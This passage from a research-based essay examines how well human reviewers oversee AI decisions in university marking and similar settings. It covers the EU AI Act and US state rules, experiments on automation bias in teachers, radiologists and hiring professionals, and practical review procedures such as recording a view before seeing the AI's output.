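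The Act also explicitly requires that reviewers be able to remain aware of automation bias. This matters most for systems that make recommendations, such as a suggested mark. A provider could put a warning on the screen, but the Act doesn't specify how the provider would know whether the warning had worked. Reviewers who are aware of the bias may also still be affected by it.

The provider has to enable reviewers to interpret the output correctly. A lecturer who sees "58" should be able to tell whether it is a proposed mark, a rank within the class or a measure of the system's confidence.

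Reviewers must then be able to decide not to use the system in a particular case, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. For example, the Viennese lecturer could mark an unusual essay without the AI.

Finally, reviewers must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it, with a stop button or something similar. A lecturer who finds that the system is giving zero to every essay with a table in it should be able to have the marking stopped, because overriding the marks one at a time would not help students whose essays other lecturers were reviewing.

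These rules do not require a person to approve every mark. Article 14 requires human confirmation of each result only for biometric identification, the recognition of people by features such as their faces. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other uses, the oversight measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting.

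The Commission's 2020 white paper on AI already set out several forms of human oversight, according to *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025). They include approval before an output takes effect, review afterwards, live monitoring, and built-in limits at which the system hands the decision to a person. An expert group advising the Commission also thought that intensive testing could make up for weaker human supervision. Griesel and Matschak, writing about the draft Act, found it unclear how providers could meet such demanding requirements in products whose whole purpose is to save money by deciding autonomously. The final wording leaves much of that difficulty in place, since a reviewer who studies every output properly may use up the time the system was supposed to save.

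Article 26 requires the university, once it has bought the system, to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The support requirement is the most promising one for an overworked reviewer, but the Act sets no minimum time per essay or maximum number of cases. A university could therefore argue that a day's training and a helpdesk were enough.

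The university also has to ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must monitor the system and report serious incidents. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend its use and notify the provider and the authorities. It has to keep any of the system's automatic logs that it controls for at least six months. If the system makes or helps to make decisions about people, the university has to tell them that it is using the system.

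Article 86 adds a right to an explanation for people significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system. The explanation must cover the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Metikoš had criticised the Commission's original proposal for lacking such a right. The right applies even when the decision is not solely automated, so it will partly fill the gap that the Amsterdam court left.

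Annex III of the Act lists four educational uses as high-risk:

- determining access or admission to education, or assigning people to institutions
- evaluating learning outcomes, including where the results steer a student's learning
- assessing the level of education that a person will receive or be able to access
- monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour by students during tests

Article 6(3) can exempt a listed system from these rules. The resit AI is not obviously on the list, because judging whether a student was in hospital is neither admission nor an evaluation of what she has learned. A university in the EU could therefore buy such a system without Article 14 applying to it, although the GDPR would still apply.

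The EU has postponed the rules for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary of the amendment, systems already on the market by then will come under the rules only if someone substantially modifies them later. Systems intended for use by public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. If a public university counts as a public authority, it could lawfully use an older marking system for several years before anyone has to redesign it for human oversight.

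### California and Colorado

Regulations under California's privacy act cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so whether they apply depends on what counts as human involvement. The person involved must know how to interpret and use the output, have the authority to make or change the decision, and analyse the output together with any other relevant information. A reviewer who reads only the AI's summary of a hospital letter would struggle to meet the last condition.

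The Californian regulations took effect in January 2026, but businesses already using such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with this part. Those decisions include ones about admissions, educational credentials, suspensions and expulsions. However, the privacy act generally covers only for-profit businesses, so it doesn't apply to most universities.

Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, covered AI that was a substantial factor in important decisions, including those about education, whether or not the decision was solely automated. It gave people a chance to appeal an adverse result, with human review where technically feasible. A university could not have avoided these duties by adding a reviewer. Legislators began revising the Act before it took effect, first postponing it from February to June 2026, so an institution in Colorado needs to check the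 text now in force.

### Powers without a catch rate

These laws deal mostly with what reviewers are able and allowed to do. They rarely specify what share of the AI's wrong outputs reviewers must notice and correct. Article 15 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to state how accurate the system is, but there is no matching figure for a human reviewer, such as a lecturer who checks the marks an AI gives.

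The ICO comes closest in its advice on human intervention. It tells institutions to monitor how often reviewers change decisions after a challenge, because frequent changes may point to a fault in the system. This is useful, but it counts only mistakes that somebody complained about, so it misses the student who believes a mistaken refusal email and never replies.

There are sensible reasons not to set a legal minimum for the share of errors a reviewer must catch. Lecturers can disagree about whether an essay deserves 58 or 64, so it is not always possible to say which outputs were wrong. A single threshold for essay marks, credit and stroke diagnosis would also make little sense. But without a minimum, two very different reviews can look the same to a regulator. Suppose two members of staff each receive a hundred drafted refusals, ten of them clearly wrong. Both have the training and authority,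 open every file and leave a note of what they considered. One finds nine of the mistakes and the other finds two, but both meet the usual legal criteria for meaningful involvement.

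## Do reviewers catch the AI's mistakes?

Measuring how often reviewers catch mistakes requires knowing which outputs were wrong, and everyday approval records do not show this. Researchers therefore plant mistakes and see how reviewers respond. Reviewers miss many of them, even when the right answer is on the screen, and they also change outputs that were right.

### Harsh and lenient marks

In the experiment closest to university marking, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026, *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*) gave each of 1,339 working schoolteachers in Greece one student exercise in their own subject, already marked 5 out of 10. The exercise had five answers, and a list showed which were right. About half the teachers, chosen at random, read that a colleague had given the mark, and the rest read that an AI system had.

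The 5 was always either too harsh or too lenient. Some teachers saw a student with four right answers, who deserved an 8, and others saw a student with one right answer, who deserved a 2. Each teacher then entered the mark they thought the work deserved. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards.

They measured the distance between each teacher's mark and the fair one, which they call the grading fairness gap. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged had a gap of three points. For harsh marks, the average gap was 1.39 points when the mark came from a colleague and 1.59 when it came from the AI. After adjustment for the teachers' subject, county and personal characteristics, the AI label added 0.30 points, or 22% of the colleague's gap. The raw difference of 0.20 points is only about 14%, so part of the 22% comes from the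 adjustment.

Three tenths of a point is not much for one student. It is more worrying that roughly half of the three-point error went uncorrected, no matter who was said to have made it, even though these teachers knew the subject and had a list of the right and wrong answers in front of them.

For lenient marks, the average gap was 1.94 points when the mark was labelled as a colleague's and 1.82 when it was labelled as the AI's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, although a combined analysis found that the AI label mattered more when the mark was harsh. Under both labels, teachers left more of the error in place when the mark was lenient than when it was harsh.

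After marking, the teachers rated the original grader on ability, intent, fairness, responsibility and how well they understood its reasoning. In the harsh case, perceived ability statistically accounted for about 73% of the AI label's effect and perceived responsibility for about 47%. The shares add up to more than 100% because the two overlap. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou explains the effect by saying that people read strictness as competence and do not give a lenient AI the same benefit of the doubt.

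The evidence for this explanation is weaker than for the main result. The ratings came after the marks, so a teacher who had left a low mark in place may have rated the grader's ability highly to justify that decision. Even when the AI was harsh, the teachers rated it as less able than the colleague, though by a smaller margin, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to its competence. As Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, the teachers' distrust of AI did not make them more vigilant.

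The AI label had a clear effect on teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. The effect was close to zero among teachers who were older, had only a bachelor's degree, taught science or felt less confident with technology. Some of these differences are uncertain because the groups' ranges overlap. If they hold, a university that asks the teachers most confident with technology to supervise a new marking system may be choosing the people least likely to correct its harsh marks.

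Goulas and colleagues note that the results may not apply in other countries, and that their sample was somewhat older and better educated than Greek teachers in general. Each teacher marked only one exercise, and the checklist made the fair mark unusually easy to work out. Real marking involves ambiguity, time pressure and tiredness, which could make people rely more on the AI or more on their own judgement. The AI in the experiment also gave no reasons for its mark, whereas a current system would probably explain its mark in a fluent paragraph.

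### The effort of correcting

A reviewer who spots a mistake still has to act on it, which can take work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the effect of that work on 2,784 people recruited online. Each person looked at ten tables from company reports. A statement above each table gave the company's greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI", and the person judged whether it was correct. The researchers had written the statements themselves, so they controlled the errors.

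The researchers varied three things at random. Half of the participants had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected a statement, while the others could simply mark it as incorrect. The first three statements were either all correct or all incorrect. Half of the participants could win a £0.75 bonus if they finished among the most accurate 10%. The results come from the last seven tables, four with an incorrect statement and three with a correct one.

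People who had to supply the right figure rejected fewer statements, and missed more of the wrong ones, than people who could just click. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this as evidence of automation bias. But the people who had to supply the figure also rejected fewer of the right statements, so their overall accuracy was no lower. It was 68%, against 66% for the other group, and that small advantage disappeared in a fuller analysis.

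So extra work discourages good overrides as well as bad ones. Whether that matters depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the resit case, wrongly upholding a refusal harms the student far more than wrongly granting her a resit, so a university should not make it harder to reverse a refusal than to approve it. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group of people judge the outputs and another correct those the first group rejects.

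The bonus made no meaningful difference, perhaps because it was small or people were already trying. Three wrong statements at the start did not make participants more suspicious later.

The kind of error mattered much more. Participants caught 82% of the statements with a spelling mistake, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of those that took a real figure from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of the errors that required applying the rules about which figures counted, although those rules were at the bottom of every screen. One correct statement also required specialist knowledge, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly. The misread discharge letter is closer to the harder errors than to a spelling mistake, because the reviewer has to connect a date, the length of a stay and a rule about evidence.

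People with a more favourable view of AI caught fewer of its mistakes. This result is weaker than the others because the researchers could not assign attitudes at random and measured them for fewer than half of the participants. The experiment also had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how many mistakes the AI's suggestions caused. No participants saw the same suggestions labelled as a colleague's.

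### Discriminatory recommendations

Bias can be harder to spot than a wrong figure in a table, because no single recommendation may look wrong. If an AI slightly favours men, each man it prefers could plausibly be the better candidate. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, tested whether professionals would counteract such an AI. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany.

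Each professional chose between two applicants twelve times, either to hire or to lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and played a game about repaying a loan. The professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done well. One group of 460 decided alone. Another 474 had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The remaining 477 had a "generic" AI that took both into account, favouring men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

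Despite the warning, they followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the other group followed the fair one. Without AI, professionals had somewhat favoured women and Germans. With the discriminatory AI, they discriminated against women and Italians. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

Participants did all this while following the AI in only 55% of cases, according to a conference abstract by Gaudeul and colleagues. A coin toss between two applicants would agree with the AI half the time. Most participants would have earned more by always following it. An AI can therefore change who gets hired even if reviewers often depart from its recommendations, because a small push in the same direction on every choice is enough. An employer who saw that staff departed from the AI in 45% of cases would probably conclude that they were exercising independent judgement.

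The EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarised the experiment for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. That conclusion is fair for people who see one pair of applicants at a time. A more specific warning at the moment of decision might help. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), 48 non-experts saw a picture of an AI's supposed ethnic bias beside each parole recommendation, and they made less biased decisions than when they worked unaided. But the recommendations were balanced across groups, so the participants did not have to catch a biased one.

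### Selective deference and ignored advice

People defer to AI selectively. Gaudeul and colleagues cite work by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) on "selective adherence", which means relying on an algorithm's advice when it supports what one already believes. They conclude that the professionals in their study did this, following the discriminatory AI more often when its advice matched their own preferences.

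Their figures support a more modest reading, because the professionals' own preferences affected their choices just as strongly when they had no AI. Someone who prefers to hire men will often agree with an AI that prefers men, without being swayed by it.

Selective adherence could still do a lot of damage in a university, because it affects which of the AI's mistakes get through. Suppose the resit reviewer thinks most students exaggerate their illnesses. He will probably query a draft that wrongly grants a new sitting and approve one that wrongly refuses it. He might catch a respectable share of the mistakes overall, but nearly all the ones he missed would be wrongful refusals.

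Other studies find that people mostly make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with the American public. It counted a switch from a participant's own answer to an AI's wrong answer as automation bias, and found a rate of 9.0% among the public and 3.9% among the cadets. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The cadets' training may have protected them from bad advice, but it did not seem to make them more willing to accept good advice.

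These participants had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. The resit reviewer reads the draft refusal before he has formed any view, so he may well be easier to influence.

Professionals can undervalue AI too. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found the same tendency in an online fact-checking experiment, and that people made less effort when the AI was confident. One of the researchers said in an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that the main cause was overconfidence. People treated their own information as far more accurate than it was, which did more harm than underrating the AI.

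People can undervalue an AI and still check its work less carefully when it sounds sure. A reviewer can skim a file because the AI is confident, then trust their own hasty impression too much. When this happens, the AI's confident mistakes are the most likely to get through.

### Does a reviewer improve on the AI alone?

Reviewers who ignore good advice can turn correct outputs into wrong ones. Suppose an AI handles 1,000 requests and gets 900 right. A reviewer catches 60 of the 100 mistakes, a decent rate, but also overturns 72 of the 900 correct outputs, so 112 decisions are now wrong instead of 100. The university has paid for a review that made its decisions slightly worse, and it could not tell this from the catch rate alone.

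Similar results were common in research on earlier models. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone (a standard deviation is a measure of how widely scores spread), but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

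The losses came in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, as a reviewer does when approving or rejecting a draft. In creation tasks, such as writing text or making images, people and AI together did better on average than either alone. There were few results for creation tasks and the gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was clear.

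The results also depended on whether people or the AI were better at the task alone. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people identifying birds in photographs were right 81% of the time alone, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI again 73%, and the two together 69%, so people would have done better to accept everything the AI proposed. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but their analysis did not test it.

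Most of that research involved older kinds of AI, but the pattern also holds for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. People with generative AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure comes only from the minority of experiments that also tested the AI alone. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand, but the results closely match those from 2024, which makes a gross error less likely.

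The update included only peer-reviewed experiments, which take time to publish, so many probably tested models that are now out of date. Stronger models are still unlikely to make ordinary human review effective, because as AI improves, more tasks will resemble the hotel reviews, where the person performs worse than the AI. Both analyses also offer tentative evidence for dividing the work, so that people and AI handle different parts of a task.

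The averages are a limited guide for universities because they cover many kinds of joint work, not just sign-off, and because in many of the tasks the person and the AI had the same information. A member of staff who remembers the email from the student's mother knows something the AI does not, and an override based on that knowledge is much less likely to be a mistake.

### Skill, accountability and practice

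Researchers have randomised the direction of the AI's error and the effort needed to correct it, which gives fairly direct evidence that both affect what reviewers catch. The evidence on reviewers' skill, accountability and repeated exposure to the AI is less direct, because researchers mostly have to compare different people or studies.

Skilled reviewers are probably much better at catching the AI's mistakes. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, cites earlier research in which less experienced physicians were more likely to change their diagnosis when a computer disagreed. Among the studies covered by the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), five of those that found automation bias used online workers with no knowledge of the task or stake in it. Three studies of experts doing something close to their real work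 found much weaker evidence of bias, and the four that found none all used such experts.

These are only a handful of studies, and the Greek teachers' results are a reason not to rely on them. The teachers had about twenty years' experience on average and were marking their own subject, yet they left much of the AI's error uncorrected. Those who had taught longer were no less deferential to the AI. A university would be safer testing whether a reviewer can reach the right answer unaided on the relevant kind of case than assuming that a senior person can.

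There is less evidence on accountability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accountability, the task and the interface among the things that appear to affect automation bias. The effect of accountability presumably depends on what reviewers have to answer for. The Polish job centre counsellors had to answer for changing a category but not for accepting one. This kind of accountability makes people override less, whether or not the computer is right. In follow-up interviews and workshops, some of the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

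The effect of repeated exposure is the hardest to judge, because most experiments are short. The Greek teachers typically spent about seven minutes on the whole survey, whereas a university reviewer may use the same system for years. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they get used to an algorithm. Over time, reviewers might come to trust it too much, stop paying attention to its alerts, or learn when it is reliable, and a trial that reports one average cannot show which.

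People are more likely to learn if they find out whether they were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten had given participants this feedback. When people got both feedback and an explanation of the AI's output, they tended to do better with the AI than either did alone, though the estimate was uncertain. When they got an explanation but no feedback, they did clearly worse with the AI than the better of the two did alone. None of the studies had assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the studies may explain this result.

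Reviewers may improve little with practice unless they get good feedback. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations over several rounds, even with an explanation of how it worked. They also mention child welfare experts in the UK who did correct an algorithm's wrong advice. But the resit reviewer will find it hard to improve, because he hears about a wrong refusal only if the student challenges it.

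## How should a review be carried out?

The member of staff who refused the resit started with the AI's summary, score and draft, so he had little chance to form a view of his own. A better review would begin with the student's documents and bring in the AI later. For the resit request, it would have seven steps:

1. Read the source material, which here means the student's request and the hospital letter. A reviewer who starts with the AI's summary inherits any mistake in it.
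2. Form a view and save it in the record. A single sentence will do, such as "Grant, because she was in hospital on the day of the exam." This guards against anchoring. It also makes it harder for reviewers to persuade themselves later that they had agreed with the AI all along.
3. Look at the AI's output. Reviewers overlook things too, and the AI may have picked up a rule or a page that they missed.
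4. Explain any difference by finding the fact or rule behind it. Here, the AI's draft takes no account of the length of the hospital stay. This step guards against both giving in to the AI and dismissing it, because "it is usually right" and "I trust my own judgement" do not explain anything.
5. Add any context the AI lacked, such as the email from the student's mother. Otherwise the decision may fit the file but not the student.
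6. Decide, choosing from everything the rules allow. An "approve" button draws attention to one outcome, and a reviewer may forget that they could also hold the case and ask for a clearer letter.
7. Give reasons that the student could contest. She can't do much with "insufficient evidence", but if the university tells her that the letter does not cover Tuesday, she can show that it does. This gives her a way to correct a mistake that got past all the other steps.

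Reviewers need not keep the steps strictly apart. A reviewer who already remembers the mother's email will use it from the start. The later prompt is for context they have not yet looked for.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a similar approach for doctors, who would form their own hypotheses before consulting an AI, treat its output as one piece of evidence and check any disagreement. Sánchez offers this as a framework, not a tested method. Saving a view early helps because people can only assess a system if their judgement is at least partly independent of it, as *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* points out.

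The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, suggests giving reviewers standard procedures and checklists. The ICO also expects institutions to log overrides, the reasons for them, and what reviewers considered in reaching their final decisions. Universities should not drop the log of considerations to save time. If reviewers only have to write something when they override, approving will become the easier choice, as it was for the Polish job centre counsellors.

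### What context adds

Looking for context takes time, so it matters whether the context improves decisions. Agarwal and colleagues tested this in their radiology experiment, in which 227 professional radiologists diagnosed chest X-rays of past patients. The radiologists saw each X-ray either alone or with the patient's clinical history, an AI's predictions or both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI had learned only from X-rays and gave a probability for each possible finding.

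A patient's history can change what an X-ray means. A shadow could be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has had a persistent cough, pus from pneumonia is a likely explanation, but without a cough, cancer becomes more likely. The AI had no information about coughs.

The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists. Seeing the patient's history reduced the average gap between the two by a modest 4.0%. Seeing the AI's predictions did not reduce it on average, even though the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists also took about 4% longer with the AI.

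When the radiologists could see the AI's predictions, their estimates moved 18.3% closer to them. This helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when it was uncertain, so the effects roughly cancelled out.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how a radiologist's belief changes, expressed in log odds (the logarithm of the odds that the patient has the condition):

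new log odds = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × (the radiologist's own log odds)

Someone who combined the two perfectly would have *b* and *d* both equal to 1, and would count only the part of the AI's evidence that was new to them. The researchers estimated *b* at 0.26 and *d* at 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI far too little weight. If that had been their only mistake, the AI would still have helped them, though less than it could have. But they also treated its prediction as independent evidence, although they and the AI had looked at the same X-ray.

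Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI's prediction would multiply those odds by four if it were new evidence, but it is based only on the same shadow, so she should stay at 20%. With the estimated weights, she moves to about 30% because she counts the shadow twice, even though she gives the prediction less weight than new evidence would deserve.

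A lecturer who finds an essay weak may become more certain when the AI also rates it as weak, even if both judgements were based on clumsy English. A reviewer who agrees with the AI should therefore ask whether it used any evidence they had not already considered.

Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's prediction does not solve this problem. The researchers estimated the weights from radiologists who had diagnosed the same patients with and without the AI, some of whom always worked without it first. The radiologists still combined their own judgment with the AI's prediction badly. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that either the radiologist alone or the AI alone should decide most cases, and that few should go to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction. When missing a disease is harmful enough, radiologists should be involved in about half the cases, mostly without the AI.

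This is a serious objection to any review in which a person looks at the AI's output. But nobody in the experiment had to explain why they and the AI differed, and the AI gave only probabilities. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to generative AI and whether training would help. A current model could also read the patient's notes, which would remove some of the radiologists' advantage. It would still lack any information that was not written down or that it could not search, which in a university can be a great deal.

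### Child-welfare staff and faulty scores

In an older case, trained staff made good use of information that an algorithm had got wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, an algorithm gave them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records about the family. For some of the highest scores, investigation was "mandatory" unless a supervisor agreed otherwise.

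A technical fault caused the system to miscalculate some of the records, often entering zero, and so to display some wrong scores. Most were close to the correct ones. The fault gave the researchers a rare chance to study real decisions about children made with faulty scores, because deliberately showing staff wrong scores in an experiment would have been unethical.

Staff often compensated when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. They seem to have picked the right families. When social workers followed up, they opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

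Staff were worse at disregarding scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of the cases that the system marked as mandatory, and still investigated 57% of those it had marked by mistake. Some of those investigations may have been justified for other reasons, since the score was never meant to decide the outcome on its own.

These figures don't show that anyone noticed the fault. Staff may have listened to the call, found it worrying and given the score little weight. They had access to the call and to the full records, which still held the correct information. They had also learned the job before the algorithm was introduced. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that both helped, although they could not test this by looking back at past decisions. Staff who start after a university introduces an AI will not have had that practice, so it would be sensible for them to decide some requests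 without the AI.

### Who looks first

The seven steps have the person make a provisional decision before seeing the AI's advice, which has drawbacks. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) compares research on this "human-first" approach with research on "AI-first" work, in which people see a recommendation and accept or reject it. People are faster and more confident when they see the recommendation first. When they decide first, they rely less on wrong advice, but experts also make less use of the AI even when it is more accurate than they are.

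*Who Goes First?* (2022) also found that clinicians relied less on wrong advice when they interpreted medical images before seeing it. This matters because most studies of the question have used online workers, and experts with long-established routines may behave differently.

Whether reviewers should record their own view before seeing the AI's recommendation depends on how good the AI is and which mistakes do more harm. If the AI is much more accurate than its reviewers, recording a view first may lead them to reject a lot of good advice. For a resit request, the reviewer should usually go first, because reviewers can understand the facts, a wrongful refusal does far more harm than a wrongful approval, and a recorded view is some evidence that somebody read the letter. Requiring reviewers to explain any difference between their view and the AI's may also stop some of them from ignoring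 the AI when it is right, though this is not an established finding.

The software has to prevent reviewers from opening the AI's output until they have saved their own view. Otherwise, some will look at it first when they are busy. The software has to hide the AI's summary as well as its score and draft.

### Five ways to combine human and AI marking

An exam board can build the order into its process instead of relying on each marker to follow it. In January 2026 Ofqual, England's exams and qualifications regulator, published Williamson's *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper that compares five possible arrangements for doing this and finds problems with all of them.

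The cheapest option is for the AI to mark everything while people check a sample, although Ofqual's rules do not allow AI to be the sole marker. The exam board would have to prove that the marks were valid, reliable and unbiased, and experts do not agree on what evidence would be enough. It would also have to keep monitoring how well the checkers worked. If a checker found a wrong mark that nobody could explain, people might have to re-mark every script. If someone could explain the error, they could re-mark only the affected scripts, but those students would then be marked on slightly different criteria from everyone else.

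Williamson sees "no efficiency gain" in having a person review every AI mark instead, and a risk that reviewers will anchor on the AI's marks or review them uncritically. This seems right for the marking itself, because nobody can judge a mark properly without reading the script. Reviewers who work much faster than ordinary markers are probably skipping something. Even with the correct answers in front of them, the Greek teachers left about half of the error in the AI's marks. Williamson adds that any disagreement should go to a second marker, which increases the cost further. The best argument for full review is that exam boards could learn a lot from the data.

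In parallel review, a person and an AI mark the same exam script separately, and someone reviews the script again if the two marks differ widely. This avoids anchoring because the marker never sees the AI's mark. It also helps the board to spot markers whose standards have drifted. But whoever settles a difference has to understand the typical mistakes of both people and AI. The board also has to watch whether the marks differ more often for some groups of students, for instance because spelling and grammar affect the AI's marks more than the person's.

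Another option is for the AI to mark most scripts while people mark the ones it is likely to get wrong. Some students would then be marked by the AI and others by people, and the two would in practice apply slightly different criteria to anything except objective questions. The board would need to explain this to students. It would also have to test whether the system was picking out the right scripts, because no person would mark an unusual essay that the system missed.

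Finally, the AI and the person can mark different things. The AI might assess grammar while a lecturer assesses the argument. But a student could then be credited twice for writing clear sentences, once by the AI and again by a lecturer who finds the argument easy to follow.

Of the five, parallel review protects best against anchoring, but it doesn't save work compared with single marking. Suppose a lecturer and an AI separately mark each of a university's 1,000 scripts, and their marks differ by more than eight points out of 100 on 150 of them. Those 150 scripts get a second human mark. People then give 1,150 marks, which is 15% more than the 1,000 needed for single marking but well below the 2,000 needed for double marking. In return for the extra marking, the university gets a check on every script.

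The margin largely determines how much marking is needed. If the university narrowed it to four points and 400 pairs differed by more than that, the total would rise to 1,400. A wider margin would require less marking but let more mistakes through. The second marker should not see either earlier mark, or anchoring would return in the cases where the two marks disagree.

Agreement between the person and the AI does not prove that a mark is right. If both give a high mark to a fluent essay with invented sources, nobody will look at it again. The university also has to decide what mark to give the 850 scripts on which they roughly agree. If the lecturer's mark stands, the AI serves only as a check. If the university averages the two marks, another option in the research Williamson reviews, the AI affects almost every student's result.

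### Screens that make people think, and explanations

Parallel review needs two complete judgements of every case. A less labour-intensive approach is to design the screen so that a single reviewer has to think. *Cognitive forcing functions* are design features that interrupt quick, habitual decisions. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), they originated in fields such as medicine and aviation, with checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". In AI tools, they may require people to commit to an answer before they see the recommendation, or to consider why it might be wrong. Others show the recommendation only on request or after a delay.

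These features reduce reliance on wrong advice, and in one-off decisions they do so more consistently than explanations. But they take extra time, and people often find the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome. They also don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing features failed to reduce the bias that the AI's recommendations caused. They failed particularly with people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who may be the people a university most wants to slow down.

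Explanations are meant to help people understand how the AI works and when to trust it, whereas forcing functions make them consider the evidence for themselves (*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, 2026). An explanation can make people more likely to accept a recommendation even when it is wrong. Across five studies with 731 participants, also cited in *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone.

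This suggests judging an explanation by how easily the reviewer can check it. If the resit AI highlights the date and the words "four-day stay" in the hospital letter, the reviewer can check its claim in seconds. If it writes a paragraph about the weakness of the evidence, the reviewer has to read the whole letter to know whether the paragraph is true, and may well not bother. A written explanation may not even describe how the AI reached its output. Williamson cites a warning from research on GPT-4, an older model, that the reasons it gave for a mark could be rationalisations of a biased mark. Reviewers should therefore use explanations mainly to find evidence, and judge that evidence for themselves.

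A system can also withhold advice when it is unlikely to help. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) reports a large experiment in which people made better decisions with this selective advice than when they received advice every time. Selective advice also helped them learn. This fits the radiology results, where the AI did harm when it was unsure. But the system has to predict when a reviewer needs help, and a university would have to check that withholding advice did not leave some students' cases with less scrutiny.

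*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that different tasks may need different kinds of support. It also warns against judging that support only by how much people trust it or how confident they feel. A reviewer may like a fluent explanation and still miss the mistake in it.

### The Swedish breast-screening trial

In the MASAI trial of breast screening in Sweden, AI determined how many radiologists read each scan. In standard practice, two radiologists read every scan. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard practice or to screening with AI support.

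In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe how the AI gave each scan in the AI-supported group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more.

Radiologists could see the AI's risk score from the start but saw its marks only after reading each scan without them, so the trial mixed the two orders of viewing. The AI also somewhat influenced the decision itself, because the researchers told radiologists to call back women in the top 1% of risk unless the alarm was obviously false.

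In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report that AI-supported screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard practice. Radiologists carried out 44.2% fewer readings with AI support (61,248 compared with 109,692), and false alarms did not rise significantly.

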